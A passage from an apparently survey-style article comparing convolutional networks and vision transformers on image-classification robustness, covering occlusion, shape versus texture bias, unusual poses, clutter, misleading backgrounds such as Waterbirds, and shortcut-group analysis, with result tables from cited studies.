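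Other changes favoured ConvNeXt. It kept more correct answers when the camera was above the object, and on average when the camera circled the object or the object turned on the spot. Exceptions included a sharp drop for the small ConvNeXt when the camera was low. When the object shrank, ConvNeXt was much more robust in three of the five pairs. In the other two, the models were similar, with Swin slightly ahead on very small objects. For both families, larger models and more pre-training data improved robustness to every kind of change.

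The simulation isolates the effect of each change better than photographs do, but it contains only one kitchen, and its three simple occluders cannot represent everything that hides an object. Swin's small lead also did not appear on occluded-PASCAL3D+, where ConvNeXt was 4.7 points ahead of Swin-T at the highest occlusion level. Which model does better seems to depend on the objects, the occluders and the further training.

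### Two ways of combining the visible parts

Two models can be equally accurate on occluded objects but use the visible parts differently. *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* (Jiang, Khorram and Li, 2022) distinguishes two patterns. A compositional model adds up evidence from many parts, so losing one part lowers its confidence only a little. A disjunctive model can be confident from any one of several small sets of parts, but its confidence drops sharply if a set is incomplete.

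A compositional bus classifier might be 90% confident when the wheels, windows, door and destination sign are all visible, 80% without the door, and 65% without the door and the sign. A disjunctive one might be 90% confident with just the wheels and the door, or just the windows and the sign, but only 20% confident with just the wheels and the sign. Both can recognise a partly hidden bus, but the compositional classifier needs enough visible parts in total, while the disjunctive one needs at least one complete set, such as the wheels and the door.

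To measure this, Jiang and colleagues divided each of 5,000 ImageNet pictures into 49 squares and blurred the squares they wanted to remove. They searched for minimal sets of squares that gave a model at least 90% of its confidence on the full picture. They then removed squares from these sets one at a time and counted the smaller sets that still gave at least 50% of the original confidence. A compositional model should have many of these partial sets:

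| Model | Minimal sets per picture | Squares per minimal set | Partial sets per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, older training | 6.8 | 7.3 | 297 |
| ResNet-50, one newer recipe | 11.0 | 5.9 | 569 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 10.3 | 6.1 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S | 9.0 | 7.7 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S, trained to imitate a convolutional model | 10.2 | 5.8 | 468 |

By this measure, ConvNeXt is much closer to Swin than to ResNet-50, and training DeiT to imitate a convolutional model makes it resemble one. The newer ResNet-50 training recipe, which uses more augmentation, produces more alternative sets, but the model is still far less compositional than ConvNeXt.

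Jiang and colleagues then changed parts of ConvNeXt and Swin to find what produces the partial sets. Smaller filters in ConvNeXt and smaller attention windows in Swin cut the number of these sets by about 40%. The largest effect came from normalisation, the step that rescales a network's internal numbers between layers. ResNet uses batch normalisation, which rescales each feature separately, while transformers and ConvNeXt use layer normalisation, which rescales the features in relation to one another.

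Replacing layer normalisation with batch normalisation reduced the number of partial sets by almost 80% in both modified models, from 3,090 to 673 in ConvNeXt and from 4,276 to 943 in Swin, with no loss of accuracy on ImageNet. Group normalisation, which rescales features together as layer normalisation does, kept the numbers high. Jiang and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation allows a few strong features to dominate the prediction, and in the ConvNeXt variants the strongest features were indeed much more dominant with it.

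This weakens any explanation of robustness to occlusion that relies on attention alone. Swin loses most of its compositional behaviour when its normalisation changes, even though it still uses attention, and ConvNeXt has that behaviour without attention. Normalisation may help explain why ConvNeXt copes with deleted patches so much better than ResNet-50. However, the experiments measure confidence on pictures with blurred squares, so they don't show that a ResNet with layer normalisation would recognise more objects behind fences or cars. Jiang and colleagues leave open which of the two patterns is better.

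They also tested whether the models rely on the same parts of a picture by finding the regions most important to one model and showing only those regions to another. Every kind of model classified pictures well from regions chosen for older convolutional models, but the older models did much worse with regions chosen for ConvNeXt. The same occluder can therefore hide what one model relies on while leaving enough visible for another to classify the picture. Averaging the predictions of ConvNeXt-T, Swin-T and a ResNet-50 gave 82.9% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures, compared with 82.1% for the best of the three alone, so their errors differ at least somewhat even without occlusion.

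## Unusual shapes, poses and textures

An object can be in full view and still be hard to classify because it doesn't look like a typical member of its class. Its shape may be unusual, as with a car built to look like a hot dog. An ordinary chair can look strange from directly above because the seat hides the legs. An object can also have a familiar shape but an unusual texture, such as a guitar made of glass.

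These objects give a classifier different evidence. The car shaped like a hot dog still has wheels, headlights and paintwork. The chair still has its usual colour and material, but its outline may be a plain square. The glass guitar is recognisable mainly by its shape. A model that relies on shape should therefore do well on the guitar, but relying on shape may not help with the car and could cause the model to classify it as a hot dog. The best-known experiments on convolutional models and transformers use objects with the wrong surface texture, so they are only indirect evidence about unusual shapes.

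### The cue-conflict test

Robert Geirhos and colleagues introduced the cue-conflict test in 2019. Its pictures combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as the outline of a cat with the skin of an elephant. A style-transfer program makes them by keeping the layout of one photograph and repainting it with the fine patterns of another. The model chooses among 16 broad classes. "Cat" counts as a decision by shape and "elephant" as a decision by texture, and the test ignores any other answer. If a model makes nₛ decisions by shape and nₜ by texture, then

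shape bias = nₛ / (nₛ + nₜ)

A model that names the shape in 200 of the test's 1,280 pictures, the texture in 600 and something else in 480 has a shape bias of 0.25 (200 / 800). *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) gives an average of 0.96 for people and 0.21 for a standard ResNet-50. Scores like these led many researchers to conclude that convolutional models recognise objects mainly by texture.

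*Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (Tuli, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2021) compared four early vision transformers (ViTs) with a BiT model based on ResNet-50, all pre-trained on the larger version of ImageNet. The ViTs had a higher shape bias, and their errors fell on the same images as people's errors more often than the ResNet's did, as measured by κ. But the ResNet was closer to people on a measure that also considers which wrong label a model gives. Tuli and colleagues explain that shape bias can't reveal this difference because it leaves out most wrong answers.

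They then trained the smallest ViT and the ResNet further on pictures with rotations, blur, noise, missing rectangles and distorted colours. Shape bias rose in both models, which brought them closer to people on this test, but the ResNet's errors became less like people's.

The ViTs were also at least three times as large as the ResNet, and training can greatly change shape bias even when the architecture stays the same. Gavrikov and Keuper measured 48 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in how they were trained. One modern recipe gave a shape bias of 0.13, while training on pictures repainted in artistic styles gave 0.81. More data didn't necessarily increase shape bias, since a version pre-trained without labels on 100 million additional images scored 0.21, the same as the standard model.

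The formula does not measure how often a model recognises either the shape or the texture. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with two models in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. One names the shape in 8% of the pictures and the texture in 2%, and the other names them in 80% and 20%. Both have a shape bias of 0.8, although the first rarely recognises either. A model's shape bias can also rise if it becomes worse at recognising textures.

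Many of the pictures are hard to recognise. When convolutional models trained on ImageNet could choose any of its 1,000 labels, they named the shape in only 4% of the pictures on average and the texture in 21%. When the test limited them to a short list of labels, the figures rose to 20% and 30%. On these averages, the same models and pictures would give a shape bias of 0.16 with the full list and 0.40 with the short one. People also had trouble with the textures. In a study with 88 participants, agreement about them was low, with a kappa of 0.29 compared with 0.73 for the shapes.

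### Removing one cue at a time

A more basic objection is that a model's choice between two conflicting cues doesn't show which cue it needs in ordinary pictures. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the cue-conflict test measures which cue stands out more in an artificial picture. A model might answer "elephant" because elephant skin fills the frame, but still recognise an ordinary cat whose fur has been smoothed away.

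They also find three faults in how the test works. The "texture" includes colour and pieces of outline, so a model that outputs "elephant" may be responding to small shapes. The texture covers the background as well as the object, which favours texture over shape in a convolutional model that adds up evidence from the whole picture. The people in the original experiment answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

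Burgert and colleagues instead took 800 ordinary photographs from the same 16 classes and weakened one cue at a time. To disrupt overall shape, they cut each picture into nine squares and shuffled them. Shuffling 36 smaller squares also broke up local shapes, such as an ear or a wheel. A filter smoothed fine texture while keeping most edges, and turning the picture grey removed colour. Twenty people saw the same pictures for a fifth of a second each. The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and models kept:

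| | 9 squares shuffled | 36 squares shuffled | Texture smoothed | Grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, newer recipe | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXt | 94% | 61% | 91% | 96% |
| ViT | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| DeiT | 94% | 73% | 93% | 97% |
| Swin | 92% | 71% | 91% | 94% |
| CLIP's ViT | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

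Shuffling leaves the texture inside each square intact, so a model that recognised objects by texture alone should lose little accuracy. The basic ResNet-50 kept only 28% of its accuracy when the squares were small. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such models rely mainly on local shape, and that the cue-conflict test wrongly made this look like a preference for texture.

Their comparison between cues is less secure than their comparison between models, because they didn't weaken each cue equally. By their measurements, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture in a picture, while shuffling 36 squares left only 18% of the shape. The ResNet may have lost less accuracy from smoothing partly because smoothing removed less. Another experiment does support their comparison between cues. When they weakened two cues at once, accuracy was highest with only shape left, lower with only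 texture, and very low with only colour.

All the models were tested on the same altered pictures, so unequal weakening matters less when comparing models. A newer training recipe raised ResNet-50 from 28% to 62% on the small squares, almost level with the ViT. That gain is much larger than any difference between ConvNeXt and the transformers. DeiT and Swin kept about ten points more than ConvNeXt, but the versions tested have about 87 million parameters, compared with ConvNeXt's 29 million. Some training augmentations also resemble the shuffling, as Burgert and colleagues acknowledge, so a model may have been trained on similar images.

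The older claim is partly right. The basic ResNet-50 lost 20% of its accuracy when the texture was smoothed, compared with 8% for the ViT and 2% for people, so it does depend on texture more than they do. But ConvNeXt lost only 9%, so convolutional models don't have to depend on texture this much. Newer training doesn't always remove the weakness on local shape, since EfficientNet, another convolutional model, kept just 24% of its accuracy on the small squares.

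The training images also affect which cues a model relies on. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 separately on photographs, medical images and aerial images. The networks trained on aerial images depended most on texture, and most of those trained on medical images depended heavily on colour. A field of crops has no characteristic outline, so texture is a sensible cue for recognising it.

### Unfamiliar shapes and poses in photographs

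None of these tests contains an object with an unusual shape. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023) built one that does, *OOD-CV-v2*, using photographs of ten kinds of object, including cars, chairs and aeroplanes. (OOD stands for "out of distribution", or unlike the training data.) Each photograph differs from the training images in only one respect. They searched the web for phrases such as "car+hotdog" and "motorbike+batman" and discarded pictures that were unusual in more than one way. They also divided an existing dataset so that no shape or pose in the test images appeared in the training images. *OOD-CV-v2* includes 2,250 objects with unfamiliar shapes, 1,426 in unfamiliar poses and 1,382 with unfamiliar textures.

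Jesslen and colleagues used OOD-CV to test the same four standard models that they tested on occluded objects:

| Model | Unfamiliar shape | Unfamiliar pose | Unfamiliar texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 55.2% | 61.2% | 48.3% |
| ConvNeXt | 60.8% | 61.2% | 57.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 61.0% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Swin-T | 65.9% | 71.4% | 61.4% |

Swin-T does best in all three columns, and it leads ConvNeXt, which is about the same size, by 5.1 points on shape and 10.2 on pose. This is some evidence in favour of attention. But the ViT, which also uses attention, only ties with ConvNeXt on shape and does worse on texture, despite having almost three times as many parameters. ConvNeXt also beats ResNet-50 by 5.6 points on shape, so two convolutional models can differ as much on shape as ConvNeXt and Swin-T do.

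Zhao and colleagues, whose team included several of the same researchers, got a different result. They trained ResNet-50 and Swin-T with identical settings, repeated each experiment five times, and found no difference between the models beyond the margin of error. Their ResNet-50 correctly classified 83.9% of ordinary test images, 68.7% of images with unfamiliar shapes, 76.1% of those with unfamiliar poses and 67.6% of those with unfamiliar textures.

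The ResNet-50 that Zhao and colleagues trained did better on unfamiliar shapes than the Swin-T that Jesslen and colleagues trained. ResNet-50's accuracy on shapes differs by 13.5 points between the two studies, more than the 10.7 points between ResNet-50 and Swin-T in the table. Jesslen and colleagues taught each network to estimate the object's pose as well as its class, while Zhao and colleagues trained for classification alone and cropped each picture to the object. Either choice could affect one architecture more than another, so Swin-T's lead may not hold under other training.

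Attention also did not help with viewpoint in the simulated kitchen, where ConvNeXt performed better than Swin when the camera was above the object. It did not help with unusual shapes or textures in the matched comparison on ImageNet-X either.

As with occluded objects, how NOVUM combines a ResNet-50's features mattered more than whether a model used convolution or attention. NOVUM correctly classified 83.6% of objects with unfamiliar shapes, 28 percentage points more than the ordinary ResNet-50, and 88.1% of objects in unfamiliar poses.

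Unusual features also reduce accuracy more in combination than their separate effects would predict. Zhao and colleagues' ResNet-50 correctly classified only 45.7% of objects with both an unfamiliar shape and an unfamiliar texture. If each had reduced accuracy by the same proportion as it does alone, the figure would be about 55%. A slice search should therefore tag shape, viewpoint and texture separately and also check their combinations.

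The separation between factors isn't perfect. *CNS-Bench* (2025), which introduces a benchmark of generated pictures, found that a ResNet-50 was less accurate on OOD-CV's bad-weather photographs than on the generated pictures. It suggests this is because the photographs also differ from the training images in quality, size and noise. The same could be true of the pictures of odd shapes, since a photograph of a hot-dog car probably comes from a different kind of website than a photograph of an ordinary car.

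### Rendered objects seen from above

Rendering avoids this problem, because a program can turn an object or replace its surface and leave everything else alone. Leinberger (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Vision Foundation Models on an ImageNet Class-Subset*, a master's thesis at the University of Bamberg, did this with three-dimensional models of everyday objects in a video-game engine. The table shows how often three classifiers gave the correct ImageNet label, with 160 images for each viewpoint:

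| Camera position | ResNet-50 | DINOv2, large | DINOv3, large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front | 18.6% | 43.8% | 44.4% |
| Left | 9.4% | 37.5% | 43.1% |
| Back | 11.3% | 28.1% | 31.3% |
| Above | 1.9% | 18.1% | 21.9% |

ResNet-50, DINOv2 and DINOv3 all did badly on rendered objects, and worst when the objects were seen from above. From that angle, ResNet-50 recognised only three of the 160 and kept about a tenth of its front-view accuracy, while DINOv2 kept about four tenths and DINOv3 about half. Only some of the errors from above were confusions between similar classes, such as two types of bottle. DINOv2 still fell from 59.7% to 25.5% when any label from the right broad category counted as correct.

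The DINO models used here are vision transformers, but pre-training seems to explain most of their lead. Across all the rendered conditions, ResNet-50 classified 12.1% of the images correctly, a large ViT trained with labels 15.8%, and a large DINOv2 with a final layer trained on ImageNet 37.6%. The gap between the two transformers is almost 22 points, compared with less than four between the ResNet and the ordinary ViT. DINOv2's larger input images (518 by 518 pixels, compared with 224 by 224 for the other two) may account for some of its advantage. Leinberger did not test ConvNeXt, but DINOv3 also comes in ConvNeXt versions, so a future study could change the architecture while keeping the pre-training much the same.

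Changing the objects' material affected the models very differently. When every object was made of wood, DINOv2's accuracy fell only slightly, from 43.8% with the original materials to 41.9%. ResNet-50 fell from 18.8% to 6.3%, and the large ViT version of CLIP fell from 41.9% to 28.8%. The two transformers were therefore about equally accurate on the original objects but 13 points apart on wooden ones. Glass was hard for all the models, and even DINOv2 dropped to 22.5%.

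This is one student's project with few images per condition, and it gives two conflicting values for the average gain from scoring by broad category. The smaller differences, such as DINOv3's lead of about four points over DINOv2 on views from above, could easily be due to chance. The sharp drop in performance on those views is much too large to be chance, and it occurs in all three models.

### Does a preference for shape prevent failures?

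A high shape bias seems to help with pictures in which the texture is missing or wrong. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) found that convolutional models trained to resist adversarial examples had a stronger shape bias than standard ones and did better on silhouettes and on pictures repainted in another style. Gavrikov and Keuper found a moderate link among ResNet-50s without adversarial training: those with a higher shape bias tended to do better on a combined test of sketches, artistic versions of objects and repainted photographs.

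On ordinary photographs, by contrast, a higher shape bias went with lower accuracy. This held on ImageNet across the 48 ResNet-50s, with no clear exceptions. On ImageNet-A, a set of naturally difficult photographs, only models with a strong texture bias improved much. But the model with the lowest shape bias (0.13) was 10.4 points less accurate on ImageNet-A than the best model, which had a shape bias of 0.17, so shape bias alone is a poor predictor of accuracy.

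Silhouettes and sketches mostly show familiar shapes without their usual surface, like the glass guitar, so they don't directly test unusual shapes. The closest thing to a direct test is an experiment in which Zhao and colleagues added repainted pictures to ResNet-50's training, the same kind of training that produced the shape bias of 0.81. Accuracy on unfamiliar textures rose slightly, from 67.6% to 68.3%, but accuracy fell from 68.7% to 65.6% on unfamiliar shapes and from 76.1% to 75.6% on unfamiliar poses. Most of the drop on shapes was part of a general decline, since accuracy on ordinary images also fell by 2.7 points, but there was no sign that the training helped with shapes. Zhao and colleagues suggest that repainting changes the surfaces of objects without showing the model any new shapes or angles.

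They did not measure the retrained model's shape bias, so raising shape bias in some other way might still help. The comparison between architectures is also inconclusive. Tuli and colleagues found a higher shape bias in ViTs than in a ResNet. Jesslen and colleagues found that ViT-B/16 beat ResNet-50 on unfamiliar shapes, but that ConvNeXt did just as well as ViT-B/16.

On current evidence, a high score on the cue-conflict test is not a reason to expect fewer failures on unusually shaped objects. Researchers could run a better test with the 48 ResNet-50s that Gavrikov and Keuper have released. They could train all of them further on the ordinary OOD-CV images and check whether those with a higher shape bias make fewer errors on the unfamiliar shapes.

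## Cluttered scenes and misleading backgrounds

Suppose a photograph shows a gull on a lawn beside a bicycle. If a classifier answers "bicycle", the problem is clutter, because it has labeled another object in the scene. If it answers "pheasant", the problem may be a misleading background, because most birds on grass in its training data were land birds.

The two errors need different fixes. Cropping the picture to the gull removes the bicycle but leaves some of the grass. Training on more pictures of gulls on lawns weakens the link between grass and land birds, though it doesn't address the bicycle. To find out which fix a classifier needs, a developer can edit the bicycle out of one copy of the picture, replace the lawn with a beach in another, and see which copy the classifier gets right.

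### Cropping to the object

ObjectNet is a test set of 50,000 photographs that crowd workers took of household objects, with varied backgrounds and angles. In its creators' tests, leading models scored 40 to 45 points lower on it than on ImageNet. Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, suspected that clutter caused part of the drop, because ImageNet photographs often show a single object close up.

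Borji drew a box around the named object in the 18,574 photographs whose classes also appear in ImageNet. Six convolutional models (AlexNet, VGG-19, GoogLeNet, Inception-v3, ResNet-152 and MNASNet) classified the full photographs and the boxed areas alone. Accuracy was about 20 to 30 points higher on the boxed areas. For bananas, it rose from 26.9% to 70.3%.

The gain over the published ObjectNet results was smaller, about 10 to 15 points, because the models scored lower on the full photographs with Borji's code than with the ObjectNet creators' code. Even with the boxes, the models did much worse than on ImageNet, so clutter explains only part of the difficulty.

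Besides reducing clutter, a crop enlarges the object, removes most of the background and shows which object the label refers to, which matters when a photograph has several valid labels. It can also remove useful context, such as the monitor behind a keyboard. The gain from cropping therefore measures the combined effect of these changes.

In *Diverse, Difficult, and Odd Instances (D2O)*, Borji (2023) repeated the experiment on 393 photographs from 11 classes of ImageNet-A. Nine of the ten models were convolutional (AlexNet, GoogLeNet, Inception-v3, MobileNetV2, DenseNet, ResNet-101, ResNet-152 and two versions of ResNeXt), and the tenth was the transformer DeiT-B. Average accuracy rose in all 11 classes after cropping, although the crops had low resolution.

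This result is weaker evidence than the one from ObjectNet. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified, so almost any change to the pictures can correct some of the errors. This selection may also have exaggerated DeiT-S's nine-point lead over ResNet-50 on the dataset.

Neither experiment shows whether transformers cope better with clutter, and the multiple-objects factor in ImageNet-X covers too few images to settle the question.

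### Testing a slice of pictures with people

A person holding or using an object is a common kind of clutter. In *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language*, Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found it using VisDiff, a system that describes what is more common in one set of images than in another.

VisDiff samples 20 images from each set and captions them. GPT-4 proposes differences based on the captions, and VisDiff repeats this with new samples. CLIP then scores how well every image in both sets fits each proposal. VisDiff ranks the proposals by how well these scores separate the two sets, and discards those whose scores do not differ significantly between the sets.

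On 50 pairs of image sets with subtle differences, the correct description ranked first in 61% of cases and in the top five in 80%. Sets of misclassified images are less uniform than these test sets because errors rarely have a single cause. When Dunlap and colleagues swapped 30% of the images between the sets, the top-ranked description was correct in 49% of cases, down from 63%.

They then used VisDiff to compare ImageNet photographs that both ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 misclassified with photographs the models got right. The two highest-ranked descriptions were "humanized object items" and "people interacting with objects".

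To test the idea, they used the object detector DETR to find photographs with people. They kept only classes with similar numbers of photographs with and without people, so that a few hard classes could not produce a difference in accuracy. ResNet-50 correctly classified 67.24% of photographs with people and 69.96% of those without. ResNet-101 scored 68.75% and 72.30%.

This check avoids the problem in the zebra example, because DETR selected photographs without regard to whether the classifiers had classified them correctly. The models do worse when people are present, but the gaps of 2.7 and 3.6 points are well below Domino's ten-point margin for a failure slice. The gap might be larger for people handling the object, since DETR also picks out bystanders. The test doesn't identify the cause. The model may respond to the person instead of the object, or the person may cover part of the object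 or make the photographer stand further back.

Dunlap and colleagues also compared ResNet-50 with a CLIP model based on the vision transformer ViT-H. The two had similar overall accuracy on ImageNet, 75% for ResNet-50 and 72% for CLIP. In the 100 classes where CLIP had the largest advantage, "people interacting with objects" was again among the top descriptions of the images that only CLIP got right. For example, CLIP recognised 78% of missiles and ResNet-50 recognised 42%. Many of the missile pictures that only CLIP got right show people posing beside the missile.

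This result is worth testing further, but it isn't evidence that attention explains CLIP's advantage. Choosing the classes where CLIP did best leaves out any slices on which ResNet-50 was better. CLIP was also trained on captioned web images, which may explain the difference. Dunlap and colleagues did not repeat the DETR check on CLIP.

### New backgrounds behind the same object

A more direct test of backgrounds keeps the object and replaces everything around it. *ObjectCompose* (Malik, Huzaifa and colleagues, 2024) did this for 5,505 ImageNet photographs. One model outlined the object, another captioned the photograph, and an image generator painted a new background outside the outline. Some backgrounds followed the original caption, while others were brightly coloured or had strange textures. Malik and colleagues tried four prompts for colour and four for texture, and reported the one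 from each set that lowered accuracy most.

They chose photographs with clear outlines that a group of convolutional models and transformers mostly classified correctly. All the models in the table therefore start with nearly the same accuracy, which makes the other columns easy to compare:

| Model | Original | Based on caption | Colour | Texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 98.7% | 94.5% | 89.4% | 83.2% |
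| Swin-T | 98.7% | 92.7% | 86.8% | 81.1% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 99.1% | 94.6% | 92.1% | 88.5% |
| DeiT-S | 99.3% | 94.3% | 89.5% | 84.0% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 99.2% | 94.8% | 93.6% | 89.5% |
| DeiT-B | 99.4% | 95.1% | 91.1% | 86.8% |

Malik and colleagues conclude that convolutional models cope better with changed backgrounds. That holds for colours and textures, where ConvNeXt leads the DeiT of similar size by 2.5 to 4.5 points, but the two are practically tied on the more natural backgrounds based on captions. ResNet-50 beats Swin-T on all three kinds of new background. It also beats Swin-T on a second set of 1,127 photographs from COCO, where both models scored 88.6% with the original backgrounds.

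Caption-based backgrounds may be easy partly because, like the original backgrounds, they often hint at the right answer. When Malik and colleagues blanked out the object in the original photographs, a large DINOv2 still named it correctly 51% of the time. It also scored 51% with caption-based backgrounds, but about 8% with colour and texture backgrounds. The blank area had the object's outline in every case, so the outline alone cannot explain the high scores.

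A generated background might also contain stray objects, and the experiment would then be testing clutter. Malik and colleagues checked this with EVA-CLIP, an image–text model whose accuracy fell from 95.8% to 88.3% on colourful backgrounds. When they added the background to the candidate labels, as in "a photo of a fish in the vivid colorful background", accuracy recovered to 93.0%. They infer that stray objects were not the main problem. This check is indirect, but they also examined the remaining errors and found that complex patterns caused them more often than stray objects did.

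They suggest that transformers do worse because attention mixes information from the background into the representation of the object. They cite as evidence versions of DINOv2 with registers, which are extra tokens that don't belong to any patch. Registers raised the small DINOv2's accuracy from 83.9% to 85.9% on coloured backgrounds, but also from 96.8% to 97.7% on the original photographs. Swin-T does worse than ResNet-50 even though it computes attention only within small windows, so mixing across the whole picture cannot be the full explanation.

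Pre-training can also matter more than model family. The large DINOv2 with registers scored 94.6% on colours and 94.0% on textures, higher than any convolutional model in the study.

### Waterbirds on models of matched size

In ObjectCompose, the strange backgrounds are new to every model. The Waterbirds dataset instead tests what happens when the training data link a background to the wrong class. Its images show birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto land or water. Most landbirds in the training set appear on land and most waterbirds on water, and only 56 of the 4,795 images show a waterbird on land. Researchers usually report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird type and background.

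In *Attention IoU* (2025), researchers trained ResNet-18 models on versions of Waterbirds in which between 50% and 100% of the birds had their usual background. Worst-group accuracy fell from 81% to 21% as that share rose.

The best comparison of the two families comes from Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*. They fine-tuned small transformers and a BiT model based on ResNet-50, all with 22 to 24 million parameters, on Waterbirds. They also pasted each of 11,788 birds onto both water and land to measure consistency, the share of correct predictions that stay the same when the background changes.

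| Pre-training | Model | Average accuracy | Worst group | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger ImageNet | ViT-S | 96.3% | 85.5% | 93.3% |
| Larger ImageNet | BiT | 92.1% | 75.1% | 88.9% |
| Standard ImageNet | DeiT-S | 84.5% | 46.7% | 74.3% |
| Standard ImageNet | BiT | 86.3% | 63.5% | 78.7% |

On the worst group, the transformer leads by 10 points after the larger pre-training and trails by 17 after the standard pre-training. Larger models show the same reversal. Ghosal and colleagues suggest that transformers need more pre-training data to avoid relying on the background, because they lack convolution's built-in assumptions about images. But DeiT-S and ViT-S also differed in augmentation, so the amount of data may not explain the whole 39-point gap between them.

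Ghosal and colleagues also found that restricting a ViT's attention to nearby patches made it much less robust. They therefore think attention across the whole image helps the model ignore backgrounds, whereas Malik and colleagues think it lets the background influence the model's predictions. Both could be right under different conditions, since attention can pick out the bird only if the model has learned what to look for during training.

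CLIP models can fail on Waterbirds even when they have not been trained on it. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports a worst-group accuracy of 47.2% for a CLIP model with a ConvNeXt encoder. In *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (2025), a CLIP model based on ViT-B recognised only 34.6% of landbirds over water. Both convolutional and transformer models can therefore fail this way, but the difference between these results is weak evidence about which architecture does better, because the studies did not match their models or methods.

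Simply removing the background can lower accuracy on some groups. *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) tested a classifier on 1,000 Waterbirds images, first whole and then with only the parts that the paper's method had marked as foreground. Worst-group accuracy rose from 70.5% to 78.1%, but accuracy fell by about nine points on each of the two groups where the background had helped. Average accuracy hardly changed.

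Models can be trained on swapped backgrounds without discarding the setting. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) describes a method that learns to separate birds from backgrounds using 287 roughly marked examples, then generates new combinations of the two for training. The strongest existing method in its comparison also generates such combinations, but needs exact outlines of the birds.

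### Shortcut groups in ResNet and ViT

Worst-group accuracy shows that a background misleads a model, but not which parts of the image mislead it. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) looked for recurring patterns in the misleading evidence. It tested ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 on five datasets with planted spurious correlations.

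The Waterbirds experiment used three networks with the same architecture. The audited model learned to classify birds from 10,000 images, 98% of which showed the bird on its usual background. A reference model learned the same task from 10,000 images with all four combinations of bird type and background in equal numbers. A third network learned to tell land from water.

For each test image, an attribution method estimates how much each region contributed to each network's answer, and the regions are then ranked. Call the rankings *u* for the audited model, *w* for the reference model and *v* for the background model. The shortcut score is

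ρ = corr(u − û, v − v̂)

where û and v̂ are the parts of *u* and *v* that a linear regression can predict from *w*. The score is high if the audited model and the background model emphasise the same regions for reasons that recognising birds doesn't explain. A task score, calculated in the same way, measures what the audited model shares with the reference model after accounting for the background model.

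Both scores are sums over regions, so each can also be drawn as a map. The method looks for eight recurring patterns in the maps and allows an image to belong partly to several groups. Images in a group share the location of the evidence but may not share anything a person could name, so a shortcut group may not be a slice. The user also has to name the suspected attribute in advance, and Achara and colleagues suggest finding candidates with a slice discovery method such as Domino.

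To test whether the groups predict errors, the study estimated each group's error rate on half of the test images and used it to rank the other half by risk. The table shows the accuracy gap between the best and worst subgroups, followed by error rates. The rates for the riskiest fifth are calculated here from the study's averages. Each cell lists ResNet-50 first, then ViT-B/16.

| Task and misleading feature | Largest gap, in points | Errors, all images | Errors, riskiest fifth |
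|---|---|---|---|
| Blond hair, gender | 28 / 24 | 13% / 13% | 39% / 41% |
| Fluid around the lungs, sex | 41 / 37 | 24% / 20% | 47% / 58% |
| Waterbirds, background | 24 / 42 | 11% / 19% | 40% / 45% |
| Tumour tissue, medical centre | 40 / 32 | 15% / 13% | 35% / 28% |
| Melanoma, image source | 25 / 38 | 20% / 24% | 32% / 48% |

The groups do locate errors. One of the ViT's hair-colour groups had a 90% error rate among its ten most typical images, of which nine showed men and eight showed blond people. But the simpler method of ranking images by low task score alone found more errors in nine of the ten combinations of dataset and model. The groups are therefore more useful for seeing what kind of evidence goes with the errors than for finding them.

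The ViT has the smaller gap on three datasets and the larger one on Waterbirds and melanoma, so neither family is consistently better. The two models differ in size and came from different software libraries, so their pre-training recipes probably differed. If the ViT's pre-training used only standard ImageNet, its poor result on Waterbirds fits the reversal that Ghosal and colleagues found.

Balanced training data made much more difference than the choice of model. On Waterbirds, the gap was 3 points for the reference ResNet and 6 for the reference ViT, compared with 24 for the audited ResNet and 42 for the audited ViT.

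Achara and colleagues also tested whether the maps show regions that matter to the models. Covering the eighth of each Waterbirds image with the strongest task evidence lowered accuracy by 26.5 points for the ResNet and 18.5 for the ViT. Covering the eighth with the strongest shortcut evidence raised accuracy by about one point for both models but did not reduce the gap between subgroups, probably because water or land remained visible in the rest of the image.

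Changing the models' internal features worked better. Achara and colleagues weakened the features at shortcut locations and strengthened those at task locations, without retraining the audited model. This cut the gap on Waterbirds by 5.4 points for the ResNet and 9.7 for the ViT, a little under a quarter in each case. But the method needs a reference model trained on balanced data, and on Waterbirds that model already has a much smaller gap than the repaired one.

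## Label confusions and images with more than one right answer

A classifier's answer counts as an error whenever it differs from the official label, even if the label is wrong or the image has more than one right answer. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) describes an ImageNet photograph that is wrongly labelled "pier" and shows a suspension bridge and a cliff. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (Peychev, Müller and colleagues, 2024) describes an image that shows an ox, a barn and a fence. All three are ImageNet classes, but only "ox" counts as correct.

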